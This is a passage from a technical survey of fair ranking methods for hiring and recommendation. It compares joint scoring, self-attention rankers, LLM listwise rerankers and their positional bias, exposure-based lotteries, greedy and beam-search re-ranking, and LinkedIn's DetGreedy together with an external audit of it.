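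Unlike the earlier losses, this one comes from using a deterministic score, not from scoring each item on its own. Averaging across pools removes both obstacles to a single-item score, because the divisors become constants and there is only one overall gap, with one sign. The platform can therefore multiply relevance by a fixed factor for each group and sort by the result. But a small change in the factor can swap two types of item in every pool at once. In this test, sorting by relevance leaves group A ahead overall, and moving group B's items of relevance 4 above group A's items of relevance 5 puts group B ahead. Choosing between these two scores at random for each list, with the right probabilities, closes the gap and reaches the best trade-off.

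Usunier, Do and Dohmatob (2022), in *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure*, get a similar effect without a lottery by changing the scores over time. Whenever a user asks for recommendations, their algorithm calculates how much a little more exposure for each item would improve the overall objective, given the exposure so far, and sorts the items by these values. Sorting works because one more list changes a long-run average only slightly, so its effect on the objective is approximately a sum of separate effects for each item, as in DCG. An item gets a higher value while its group is behind on exposure.

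Usunier and colleagues prove that after $t$ requests, the expected shortfall from the best objective value is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{t}$. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many requests. The proof assumes that users arrive at random from a fixed distribution and that the platform already knows how much each user values each item. It also requires a smooth objective, so Usunier and colleagues use a rounded version of the fairness penalty instead of one with a sharp corner at zero.

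Whether averaging is appropriate depends on how many lists people see. In *Probabilistic Permutation Graph Search*, Vardasbi, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) found that optimising a Plackett-Luce lottery works well when a platform shows rankings for the same query many times, but less well when it shows only one, which they attribute to the lottery's high variance. Their alternative starts from a reference order and learns the probability of reversing each pair of items. If only one ranking will be shown, their method can use the best order found during the search, which sorting by Plackett-Luce scores may not reproduce.

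In hiring, a ranking is often shown only once or a few times. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) points out that a lottery over rankings can be fair to groups on average and still produce unfair rankings, and that the law may require each ranking to be fair in settings such as online recruiting.

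## Scoring all items jointly

A platform can keep score-and-sort but compute each score from the whole pool. Ai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks*, write the two kinds of scoring as functions. Single-item scoring applies the same function $u$ to each applicant separately:

$$s_i=u(x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ stands for applicant $i$'s features together with the query, and $s_i$ is the score. Joint scoring uses one function of the whole pool, which returns all the scores at once:

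$$(s_1,\dots,s_n)=f(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Replacing one applicant changes only that applicant's score in the first case, but can change everyone's in the second.

Ai and colleagues aimed to improve relevance, not fairness. In one of their examples, a user searches for a musician's name. If most of the results are recent, the user may want news or tour dates. If most are old, the user is more likely to want a biography or discography. The relevance of each result therefore depends on the other results.

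### Averaging over small groups

A simple neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, but pools vary in size. *Groupwise scoring*, the method of Ai and colleagues, trains a network on groups of a fixed size $m$ and combines the results. With groups of two, it works as follows:

1. Form every ordered pair of applicants. Three applicants form six ordered pairs.
2. Join the features of the two applicants and give them to the network, which returns a score for each.
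3. Average the scores that each applicant received across all their pairs.
4. Sort the applicants by these averages.

Suppose the network gives an applicant a score of 1 if the other member of the pair is from the same group and 0 otherwise. In a pool with two members of group A and one of group B, each member of A averages 1/2 and the member of B averages 0. If one member of A leaves and a member of B joins, the remaining member of A drops to 0 and the two members of B each average 1/2. The platform therefore ranks the larger group first in both pools, which no single-item score can do.

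The number of groups grows quickly. A pool of 100 applicants has 9,900 ordered pairs and 970,200 ordered triples. Ai and colleagues therefore shuffle the list and score only short runs of neighbours, so each applicant appears in just $m$ groups. This takes much less computation, but an applicant's score depends partly on the shuffle.

### Comparing everyone with self-attention

Pasumarthi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentive Document Interaction Networks for Permutation Equivariant Ranking*, start from a condition that a joint scorer should meet. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the input list. The scorer is *permutation-equivariant* if

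$$f(\pi(x))=\pi(f(x)),$$

which means that when the applicants change places in the input, their scores move with them. Otherwise, the final ranking would depend on how an earlier search happened to list the applicants, and would inherit its errors. Single-item scoring always meets the condition. Groupwise scoring meets it if the platform scores every group, but only approximately if it uses the shortcut.

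Their own method uses *self-attention*, the operation at the core of modern language models. Each applicant starts as a vector $v_i$ that combines the applicant's features with the query. For each applicant $k$, the network then does the following:

1. It multiplies $v_k$ with every vector in the pool, including $v_k$ itself, to measure how similar they are.
2. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
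3. It averages all the vectors with these weights, which gives a summary $z_k$ of the pool from applicant $k$'s point of view.
4. It passes $v_k$ and $z_k$ to an ordinary scoring network $u$.

In symbols, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector,

$$a_{ki}=\frac{e^{v_k\cdot v_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{v_k\cdot v_j/\sqrt d}},\qquad z_k=\sum_i a_{ki}v_i,\qquad s_k=u(v_k,z_k).$$

Real networks first multiply the vectors by learned matrices, so training determines what counts as similar. They can also repeat the operation in several layers.

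Suppose, for example, that every member of group A has the vector (1, 0) and every member of group B has (0, 1). In a pool with two members of A and one of B, each member of A places 80% of their weight on their own group, and the member of B places 50%. In a pool with one member of A and two of B, the member of A places 50% and each member of B places 80%. The scoring network can compute this share from $v_k$ and $z_k$, so its scores can depend on which group is larger.

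Self-attention is permutation-equivariant because none of these formulas uses an applicant's place in the input. Shuffling the applicants changes only the order of the terms in each sum, which doesn't affect the total. Each applicant therefore keeps the same weights, summary and score. Stacking several layers preserves this property.

### What joint scoring did for relevance

Pasumarthi and colleagues tested their self-attention network on Web30k, a public Microsoft dataset of 30,000 search queries that describes each document by 136 numbers. The network reached an NDCG of 0.466 for the top five results, compared with 0.456 for the best groupwise network. But an ensemble of decision trees that scored each document separately reached 0.492. Pasumarthi and colleagues suggest that decision trees are especially strong on small datasets with purely numerical features.

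Joint scoring also brought small gains in two Google products, measured by the average of one divided by the position of the clicked item. Compared with a network that scores each item separately, self-attention raised this average by 0.3% for document suggestions in Google Drive and by 1.2% for Gmail searches. Groupwise scoring helped in Gmail but made the Drive suggestions worse.

Self-attention was also much faster than exact groupwise scoring. It took about 13 milliseconds per query on Web30k, while scoring every pair took 2,240.

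These results date from 2019 and provide little evidence about today's best rankers. Since then, researchers have moved from comparing lists of numbers to comparing whole texts, by giving a large language model all the candidates in one prompt.

### How joint scoring escapes the impossibility result

The theorems of Singh and colleagues concern scores that the engineers fix before they see the pool. Training a joint scorer fixes only the rule for turning a pool into scores, so the scores can change from one pool to the next.

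Scoring all applicants jointly can in principle reach every trade-off between usefulness and fairness, if no two applicants in a pool are identical. For each possible pool, the scoring rule takes the order that best balances the two and gives the first applicant the highest score, the second the next highest, and so on. This rule is permutation-equivariant as long as the best order depends only on who is in the pool.

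In the earlier example, the best orders for three pairs of applicants formed a cycle. A joint scorer can produce all three orders because each pair is a separate pool with its own scores.

This shows that a suitable function exists. Whether a network can learn it from a realistic amount of data is a separate question.

### Identical applicants get identical scores

In the earlier example with three equally relevant applicants, the exposure gap is smallest, at 0.119, when the lone member of a group is ranked second. A permutation-equivariant scorer cannot produce this order because it gives the other two applicants, who are identical, the same score, and the order requires one to score above the lone member and the other below.

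*Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that any permutation-equivariant model must give identical items equal scores. Swapping two identical items leaves the input unchanged, so the scores must stay the same. But permutation-equivariance also requires the two items' scores to swap places, which is only possible if they are equal.

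With the two identical rivals tied, the scorer does best by putting the majority first, which leaves a gap of 0.315. Averaged over all pools, the scorer achieves less than a quarter of the possible improvement over single-item scoring.

The same limit appears outside ranking. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, discuss physical systems that start out highly symmetric and settle into a less symmetric state. An equivariant network cannot predict the final state, because its output must be at least as symmetric as its input. They therefore give the network an additional object that breaks the symmetry. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) describes two views of the problem. In the first, the network lacks information and needs an extra input. In the second, all the less symmetric outputs are equally valid, and the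 network should represent them all or choose among them at random.

A ranking method can combine the two ideas by giving each applicant a random number as an extra feature. The two rivals are then no longer identical, so the network can score the one with the higher number above the lone member and the other below. The scorer is still permutation-equivariant because each random number moves with its applicant. Both rivals have the same chance of coming first.

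The platform must add the noise before scoring. Suppose it instead adds separate noise to each finished score. Whatever score the lone member gets, each of its two rivals independently has some chance $p$ of finishing above it. The chance that exactly one does is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2. The best value of $p$ is about 0.62, which gives an average gap of 0.180.

| Rule | Average gap |
|---|---:|
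| Single-item score | 0.281 |
| Joint score, no noise | 0.237 |
| Joint score, separate noise added afterwards | 0.180 |
| Joint score, random number as an input | 0.089 |

Another solution is to build the list one position at a time. After one rival takes first place, the remaining rival and the lone member are different, so a rule that depends on who is already on the list can choose the lone member next.

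Zhang and colleagues propose relaxing the equivariance condition. Under *multiset-equivariance*, input order still must not affect the outputs of items that differ, but identical items may get different outputs, and which item gets which output can be arbitrary. In a test that required separating equal elements, ordinary equivariant models failed completely, while models with no such constraint needed much more training data. Few models have the relaxed property. According to *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023), most operations used in this field cannot break ties.

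Real applicants are rarely identical, but the features a platform uses may not distinguish them. For example, the network may receive the same input for two people with the same degree and years of experience. Singh and colleagues drew each list of eight items from only five types, so every list in their simulation contained duplicates.

Near-duplicates can also cause errors. Most networks are continuous functions, so similar inputs tend to get similar outputs, and Zhang and colleagues expect large errors where a network has to separate them. This is less serious for rankings, because sorting turns even a tiny difference in score into an order. If two rivals score 0.501 and 0.499, a score of 0.500 puts the lone member between them. But the network has to place that score within a gap of 0.002, and a small error would put the lone member first or last.

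### Joint models trained for fairness

The groupwise and self-attention experiments measured relevance or clicks, so they provide no evidence about fairness. The closest fairness experiment is in *Learning to Re-rank with Constrained Meta-Optimal Transport* (Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023), which trains one network to predict a fair lottery over rankings for each new query, so the platform does not have to solve a separate optimisation problem every time.

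The network receives a table for the whole pool, showing how useful each item would be in each position. It returns a number $f_i$ for each item, and a formula converts these numbers into the probability that item $i$ gets position $j$:

$$P_{ij}=e^{f_i/\varepsilon}\,e^{r_iw_j/\varepsilon}\,e^{g_j/\varepsilon}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of item $i$, $w_j$ is the weight of position $j$, and $\varepsilon$ controls how random the lottery is. The $g_j$ are determined by the $f_i$ and make the probabilities for each position add up to 1. The fairness constraint requires the two groups to have equal average exposure.

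On two web search datasets, the predicted lotteries were about as fair and useful as those found by solving each problem separately, including for queries the network had not seen. The speed-up was proportional to the average number of documents per query.

Two other papers also train models that output a lottery. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2021) limits how far each group's exposure can differ from the average, and *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) requires equal exposure in every lottery the model predicts.

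In all three, the fairness requirement applies only to average exposure over the lottery. These experiments therefore show that a model can learn fair lotteries for whole pools, but they don't test whether a joint scorer can narrow the gap within each list, so that advantage has been shown only in principle.

### Language models that rank a whole list

A language model that reads 15 résumés in one prompt is a joint scorer, because its assessment of one résumé can depend on the others. But the prompt puts the résumés in an order, and these models are generally not permutation-equivariant. Most of them process each piece of text using only what came before it, so the model can use all the other résumés when it processes the last one but none of them when it processes the first.

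Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify further causes in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*. The usual way of encoding word positions weakens the connection between distant pieces of text, and models also give extra attention to the earliest text, whatever it contains. Training data can make the problem worse, because relevant passages tended to appear early in the input in the data they examined, so a model could learn to favour early positions.

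Input order can cause unfairness when it is related to group membership. For example, a platform that lists applicants alphabetically may give an advantage to ethnic groups whose surnames tend to fall in the favoured part of the alphabet.

A language model can give two identical résumés different scores, which a permutation-equivariant scorer cannot do, but their order in the prompt then determines which one ranks first. If the platform randomly shuffles the résumés in the prompt, each of the two is equally likely to rank first. However, shuffling does not make the model more likely to put the only member of a group in the middle of the ranking.

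### Résumé order changes who wins

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. They started with résumés that met every requirement, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which version should be stronger. Human experts agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 judgements.

When two résumés appeared together, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the stronger résumé first, these two models chose it less than half the time. The models could also declare a tie, so this doesn't necessarily support Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win.

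They also gave the models four résumés at a time, in all 24 possible orders. Overall, the models were most likely to select the strongest résumé, but its chances were highest when it came last and fell as it moved towards the top.

Scoring one résumé at a time avoids this problem, and the scores reflected qualifications. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications, the average score out of 100 fell for 13 of the 14 jobs with one model and for all 14 with the others. However, the cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

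Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, tested language models on lists of 15 real résumés from a recruitment platform, each including one candidate whom a recruiter had approved for the job. They moved this candidate through all 15 positions in the prompt and measured accuracy as the average of 1 divided by the candidate's rank in the output. When they fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on lists of résumés in the ordinary way, its accuracy varied by 0.208 between the best and worst input positions. With their redesigned model, L3TR, the difference was 0.014.

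The redesign has three main parts:

- Most of the text in each résumé can no longer interact with the other résumés. Ten special tokens, or pieces of text, at the start of each résumé carry the comparisons between candidates.
- The model numbers the words of every résumé as if that résumé came directly after the job description, so no candidate is further from it than another.
- During training, each candidate gets a random label. The ordinary model had learned to prefer certain labels in certain positions, such as "A" in first place.

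The redesign also determined whether joint ranking was worthwhile at all:

| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One résumé at a time | 0.813 |
| Whole list, ordinary model | 0.768 |
| Whole list, L3TR | 0.838 |

The other 14 candidates in each list were chosen at random, so many were probably easy to rule out. A real shortlist would be harder to rank. Du and Liu leave fairness to future work. A stable ranking can still be unfair, since a model could underrate the same group wherever its members appear in the prompt.

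One of their other remedies could make unfairness worse. A simpler ranker first moves the most promising résumés to the front of the list given to the language model, because many models favour items placed there. This raised the accuracy of an untrained model from 0.228 to 0.386. But anyone the simpler ranker underrates is placed further back, where many language models are less likely to favour them. Permutation-equivariance is meant to prevent this kind of inherited error.

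### Correcting the training

Qiao and colleagues also address order sensitivity during training, in a model that ranks text passages. They first measure how often a model moves passages from each input position to each output position. They then give common moves less weight in training and rare moves more. They also rotate each training list so that every passage appears in many positions.

Averaged over ten datasets, shuffling the input lowered the NDCG of the top ten results from 0.516 to 0.498 for a comparable model without these corrections, but only from 0.524 to 0.520 for the corrected model. When the relevant passage was already among the first three in the input, another existing model did better than the corrected one, because its bias toward early passages happened to be right.

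The favoured positions also vary. Qiao and colleagues found that early passages had an advantage, while Roy and colleagues found that the last résumé did. A platform therefore cannot rely on a standard correction and has to test its own model with its own prompts.

### Equal exposure does not make rankings consistent

*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) shows that a ranker can do well on an obvious test of order sensitivity and still be very inconsistent. The test is to shuffle the input many times and check whether candidates from every input position reach the top equally often.

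Three language models received lists of films or books, each in 20 different orders. The ranking was calculated directly from the model's probabilities, so any change in the output came from the input order and not from random text generation. The table shows the results for one model and 25 films. A hit means a relevant film reached the top five. The third column is the share of pairwise results that contradict the single order that best fits all 20 rankings. Agreement is the average Kendall's tau between pairs of rankings.

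| Method | Hits | Contradictions | Agreement | Model runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 55.6% | 11.5% | 0.64 | 1 |
| Average of three shuffles | 54.8% | 8.3% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Calibration | 59.2% | 36.5% | 0.12 | Up to 10 |
| Repeated selection | 56.3% | 5.9% | 0.83 | 25 |

The calibration method estimates how the model treats each input position and corrects for it. It had the most hits and made exposure more even across input positions, but its rankings had almost nothing in common from one input order to the next. It was also the least consistent method for all three models on both films and books.

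Exposure by input position is an average, so a ranker that shuffled candidates at random would give every input position the same exposure. An auditor should therefore also check whether the ranking stays the same when the same candidates are given in a different order.

Repeated selection was the most consistent method. In each run, the model ranks the remaining candidates in shuffled order, and the top one moves to the final ranking. The method also distributed exposure fairly evenly, so consistency and even exposure can be compatible. But some disagreement remained, and the method needs one run per candidate.

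The models had only three to seven billion parameters, so larger ones may be more stable. But Roy and colleagues found strong order effects in newer and larger models, which suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem.

### Computation, explanations and incentives

Self-attention compares every applicant with every other, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of comparisons. These take little computation when a short list of numbers describes each applicant. With a language model, the amount of computation depends on the length of the text. In Du and Liu's data, a job description has 352 tokens on average and a résumé has 1,214. Putting 15 résumés in one prompt takes about 21% fewer tokens than giving each its own prompt with a copy of the job description. But if every token can interact with every other in the same prompt, the combined prompt has about nine times as many interactions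 as the 15 separate prompts together. L3TR avoids most of these by keeping the bulk of each résumé separate.

Joint scores are also harder to explain. Under single-item scoring, an applicant who asks about a low score can get an answer based on their own résumé, but under joint scoring, the score may be low because somebody else applied. Giving the details could reveal private information about that person, and the applicant has no control over who else applies.

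If a person's score depends on who else is in the pool, a recruiter also cannot compare a 0.7 from this week with a 0.7 from last week, so a platform may need a separate estimate of each person's relevance.

Finally, joint scoring may let people gain by changing the pool. With single-item scoring, an additional applicant can never move anyone up, because everyone else's scores stay the same. But suppose a joint scorer puts the larger group first and sorts by relevance within groups, and a pool has one member of group A and two of group B. The member of A is last, with an exposure of 0.50. If that person submits two slightly weaker applications under false names, group A becomes the majority and the real applicant moves up to first place, with an exposure of 1. Sellers on a shopping site could do the same with dummy products. A platform that scores jointly therefore has to check who is in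 the pool as well as what each application contains.

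## Reordering the list after relevance is estimated

A platform can also keep the same scores but change how it turns them into a list. It estimates each applicant's relevance separately, as in score-and-sort, then chooses the order based on the whole pool. The scores stay comparable between pools and easy to explain because only the re-ranking depends on who else applied.

### A table of probabilities

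*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* finds the most useful fair lottery over rankings with a linear program. For $n$ applicants, the unknowns form a table in which $P_{ij}$ is the probability that applicant $i$ gets position $j$. The program maximises the expected discounted cumulative gain (DCG),

$$\sum_i\sum_j r_i\,P_{ij}\,w_j,$$

where $r_i$ is relevance and $w_j$ is position weight. Each row must sum to 1, because every applicant gets exactly one position. Each column must also sum to 1, because every position holds exactly one applicant. Without the column rule, the program would give every applicant first place, just as a classifier can mark everyone "qualified". The column rule makes one person's gain another person's loss.

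Equal average exposure for two groups adds one more equation:

$$\sum_i\sum_j f_i\,P_{ij}\,w_j=0,$$

where $f_i$ is $1/n_A$ for members of group A and $-1/n_B$ for members of group B. The paper's two merit-based criteria have the same form with different values of $f_i$. Standard software can solve such a program efficiently. With 100 applicants it has 10,000 unknowns, whereas the number of possible orders has 158 digits.

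Suppose group A has two applicants, with relevance 0.8 and 0.7, and group B has one, with relevance 0.6. Under the usual position weights, equal average exposure means 0.71 for each group. The best table is:

| Applicant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, 0.8 | 78.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| A, 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B, 0.6 | 21.5% | 78.5% | 0% |

The expected DCG is only 2% lower than with sorting, but the applicant with relevance 0.7 is always last, behind someone less relevant. The constraint covers only group averages, so one person can bear the whole burden. The paper acknowledges that individuals within a group may still have a complaint, and suggests adding constraints for other attributes or even for single individuals.

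The platform still has to turn the table into complete rankings. If it drew each applicant's position separately, two people could get the same one. It can instead use a method called the *Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition*:

1. Find an order in which every applicant has a positive probability of their position.
2. Give that order a probability equal to the smallest of those entries, and subtract this amount from each of them.
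3. Repeat until the table is empty.

The first step always succeeds because the rows and columns have equal sums, and $n$ applicants need at most $(n-1)^2+1$ orders. The example uses two orders, ABA 78.5% of the time and BAA otherwise, and group A's stronger applicant is always ahead of the weaker one. The paper recommends tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same list.

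The paper also applied equal exposure to 25 news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance put the second source's highest-ranked article fifth, and the fair lottery moved it to first or second. The lottery hardly varied the order below the top few places, so equal exposure does not have to involve shuffling the whole list.

### Building one list at a time

The table records each person's chance of each position, but not who appears with whom, so it cannot be used to control the gap within a single list. Singh and colleagues use that gap in *Scoring Is Not Enough*. Checking every order would find the best list but is practical only for short lists, so they test two faster methods.

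The *greedy* method sorts each group by relevance and fills the list from the top. For each position, it tries the best remaining member of each group, calculates the trade-off between usefulness and fairness for the list so far, and keeps the better choice. If only usefulness matters, the result is the same as sorting everyone by relevance. When fairness matters more, the best choice for one position can rule out a better list overall.

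*Beam search*, a technique from speech recognition and translation, keeps several unfinished lists instead of one. It extends each list with the next member of each group, then discards all but the best few. At the end, it returns the best complete list.

Suppose three members of group A and two of group B are equally relevant, so that only the exposure gap matters. The greedy method starts with A, then B. Another A would leave a temporary gap of 0.18 and another B a gap of 0.23, so it chooses A. That turns out to be a mistake:

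| Method | Order | Final gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Best single-item score | AAABB | 0.302 |
| Greedy | ABABA | 0.098 |
| Beam search with four lists | ABBAA | 0.040 |

ABBAA is the best possible order. Beam search finds it because ABB is still among its four best unfinished lists after three places. If it kept only two lists, it would discard ABB and return the greedy result.

### When relevance is hard to predict

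Singh and colleagues compared both methods with a Plackett-Luce model they trained on the same trade-off. This model orders items by a lottery based on their individual scores. They varied $\alpha$, the weight on usefulness, from 0 to 1. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in relevance that the estimates explain.

| Data | Groups | Relevance estimates | Re-ranking compared with Plackett-Luce |
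|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lists of 8 | Two artificial groups | Exact | Better; beam search close to the best possible order |
| COMPAS, lists of 10 defendants | Black and white | $R^2=0.79$ | At least as good for $\alpha\ge0.2$ |
| German Credit, lists of 10 applicants | Women and men | Less accurate than for COMPAS | Better |
| MovieLens, lists of 20 films | Popular and other films | Linear model, $R^2=0.09$ | About the same |
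| MovieLens, lists of 20 films | Popular and other films | Gradient boosting, $R^2=0.11$ | Better |

On the simulated lists, the greedy method came close to the best order only when $\alpha$ was above 0.5. On German Credit, it did better than beam search when $\alpha$ was 0.2 or lower. The relevance estimates for German Credit were poor enough that Singh and colleagues had both methods pick people within each group partly at random. A thorough search for the best list helps less when the relevance estimates are wrong.

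The MovieLens results suggest that re-ranking loses its advantage when relevance estimates are very weak, but a rise in $R^2$ from 0.09 to 0.11 is a small change to have such an effect. Another explanation is that gradient boosting can learn patterns that a linear model cannot, and the Plackett-Luce model was linear throughout. The COMPAS comparison has the same problem because the re-rankers also used gradient boosting, although Singh and colleagues describe the two sides as equally powerful. German Credit is better evidence because the re-rankers won with logistic regression, which is also a linear model.

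Re-ranking has a practical advantage whichever explanation is right. If the platform changes $\alpha$, it can reuse the same relevance estimates, whereas the Plackett-Luce model has to be retrained. Vardasbi and colleagues say the same is true when a platform adds or replaces protected groups.

### LinkedIn's re-ranker

LinkedIn was the first company to describe a fair re-ranker in use on a large hiring platform. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) explains how it works in the company's search tool for recruiters. The system finds the members who match a search, scores them, and counts the men and women among them. If 40% of matching candidates are women, the target is 40% women at every point in the list.

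A target share of $p$ cannot be exact at every position, so the algorithm, *DetGreedy*, rounds. The top $k$ must contain at least $pk$ members of the group, rounded down, and at most $pk$, rounded up. At each position, DetGreedy does the following:

1. If any group is below its minimum, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from such a group.
2. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

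Geyik and colleagues use a proportional rule. If 40% of the candidates are women and every man scores higher than every woman, the rule makes the top five man, man, woman, man, woman. Its minimum number of women makes no allowance for chance, unlike FA\*IR's minimum. They chose the rule partly because it is easier to explain than a statistical test.

The method always meets its minimums with two or three groups, but can fail with four. Suppose two groups should each have 40% of the places and two smaller groups 10% each. If the smaller groups have the highest scores, they take the first two places, and both larger groups then need third place. Geyik and colleagues give another algorithm, *DetConstSort*, that avoids this by moving people it has already placed, and they prove that it always meets the minimums.

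LinkedIn considered the linear program from *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* too slow for a live search engine. Adjusting the output also suited LinkedIn better than changing how the model was trained, because it works with any scoring model and can come after other business rules, such as removing people who already work at the recruiter's company.

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the re-ranked lists. The share of searches that met every minimum rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100, the less well represented gender had on average about 77% of its target share before and 99% after. These percentages come from *MinSkew*, which rose from −0.259 to −0.011. MinSkew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's actual share to its target share, taken for the group with the lowest value. The numbers of messages that recruiters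 sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then released the method to all users of the tool worldwide.

Geyik and colleagues link the method to equal opportunity by treating everyone who matches the search as qualified. This is a low standard, since a search may specify little more than a job title and a location. The published results report only the total number of messages, so they do not show whether women received more of them.

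### An outside evaluation

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) later checked the same search tool without LinkedIn's help in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches made in New York. They inferred gender from first names, and the results matched their own manual labels 95% of the time. To estimate each group's share of the pool, they focused on narrow, job-specific searches for which they could collect the complete list of candidates.

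Women were under-represented among the first 25 candidates (the first page) in nearly every search. The gap almost disappeared after about the 75th candidate. This is partly because one woman too few is a larger share of a shorter list. It is a shortfall of 20 percentage points in a top five, 4 in a top 25 and 1.3 in a top 75. But if chance were the only cause, men would be under-represented about as often as women.

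DetGreedy could produce a consistent gap if men tended to have higher scores, because rounding would then usually favour men. But it limits the size of the gap, because any group with at least one person in the top $k$ must have more than half its expected number there. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, women's share fell as low as about 22% of the expected level. Unless that figure reflects an adjustment for lists with no women, those lists did not follow the published rule.

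The evaluation cannot establish why. LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019. Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the tool that hides candidates too far outside the searcher's network, and LinkedIn may infer some people's gender differently. The results do show that a company's successful test does not establish how its system treats people years later.

Behzad and colleagues also repeated many searches over five days and found that some groups' positions were less stable than others'. Someone who is near the top on Monday and far down on Tuesday may not be seen by a recruiter who searches only on Tuesday. No measure of a single list would detect this instability.

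### Age and other continuous attributes

All these methods need separate groups, but some sensitive attributes, such as age and income, are continuous. A platform could divide applicants at 40, but it would then treat people aged 39 and 41 as different and people aged 41 and 65 as the same. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, avoid such cut-offs by comparing pairs. Their measure is

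$$\phi=1-\frac{|N_y-N_o|}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

For age, $N_y$ is the number of pairs in which the younger person ranks higher, and $N_o$ is the number in which the older person does. A value of 1 means that both happen equally often, and 0 means that the list is strictly in order of age. If the attribute has only two values, a value of 1 is the same as pairwise statistical parity.

The algorithm starts with the list sorted by score. If the younger person is ahead in too many pairs, it swaps two neighbours with the younger one ahead, and repeats this until $\phi$ reaches the target. Each swap changes the order of exactly one pair, so it reduces the difference between $N_y$ and $N_o$ by 2. Ferrara and colleagues use this to prove that any list meeting the target must reverse at least as many pairs of the original ranking.

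However, this guarantee counts every reversed pair equally. Suppose four applicants, ranked from highest score to lowest, are aged 25, 30, 40 and 50. The younger person is ahead in all six pairs, so $\phi$ is 0, and three swaps raise it to 1. The algorithm could produce 30, 50, 25, 40, or move the lowest-scoring applicant to the top and produce 50, 25, 30, 40. Both lists reverse three pairs, so both are optimal.

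A second version reduces this problem by weighting each reversed pair by the difference in scores and always making the available swap that adds the least weight. This does not always give the lowest possible total weight. Ferrara and colleagues prove that in one special case, with evenly spaced scores that follow the attribute's order exactly, the total approaches at most 1.21 times the lowest possible. They conjecture that, with evenly spaced scores, it is always less than twice the lowest. In nearly 700,000 small examples that they solved exactly, the highest ratio was 1.46.

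They tested this version on four datasets, including 7,214 people from COMPAS and 18,692 law students. It reached the same $\phi$ as DetConstSort and FA\*IR with less loss of ranking quality, even when DetConstSort divided people into as many as ten groups. When it matched the fairness of the best competing method, its NDCG, computed with the original scores as relevance, was at least 0.98. The comparison favours the new algorithm because the older ones were not designed to improve $\phi$.

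$\phi$ can also be a perfect 1 when everyone near the top is middle-aged, if equal numbers of younger and older people are mixed together at the bottom. The measure gives no extra weight to the top of the list, so an employer who interviews five people should check those five separately.

### Biased estimates stay biased

Re-ranking takes the relevance estimates as given. Suppose the member of group B in the three-applicant example truly has relevance 0.75, equal to group A's average, but the platform's estimate is 0.6. If exposure must be proportional to relevance, that person gets exposure of 0.61 instead of 0.71, which is 14% less. An auditor who used the same estimates would conclude that the lottery was fair. Ferrara and colleagues warn that re-ranking a flawed score can give a misleading impression of fairness, and they recommend auditing the score itself.

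Equal exposure would give this person 0.71 despite the error, but the order within each group would still depend on the estimates. For example, DetGreedy can rank enough women near the top but still place mothers below other women if the scores underestimate their relevance.

Behzad and colleagues explain that LinkedIn's score combines an estimate of how qualified someone is with an estimate of how likely they are to respond to a recruiter. A group that has learned to ignore recruiters' messages could therefore rank lower without being less qualified.

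### Knowing who belongs to which group

A model trained with a fairness penalty may need group membership only in its training data, but the re-rankers described here need it for every person they rank. LinkedIn inferred gender, but race is harder to infer. Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in the company's survey. The labels the researchers generated automatically from names agreed with human annotators only 72% of the time, even with just two categories, white and other.

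Wrong group labels affect individuals as well as averages. DetGreedy may move someone down because their group was wrongly inferred from their first name, and that person would have no way of knowing. Using group membership in each decision also strengthens the legal objection that reordering a finished list resembles throwing out the results of a test.

### Fair on average or fair in each list

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* guarantees its constraints only in expectation. In the three-applicant example, neither list gives the groups equal exposure. ABA favours group A by 0.12, and BAA favours group B by 0.43. These gaps cancel out over many searches, but the average gap in a single list is 0.19. A platform that will show only one list could limit the gap to 0.12 by choosing ABA.

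Rules applied to each list separately can have the opposite weakness. When DetGreedy produces man, man, woman, man, woman, the list meets every minimum, but the women get 35% less exposure on average than the men. If men have the higher scores in every search, the same gap appears every time, so it never evens out.

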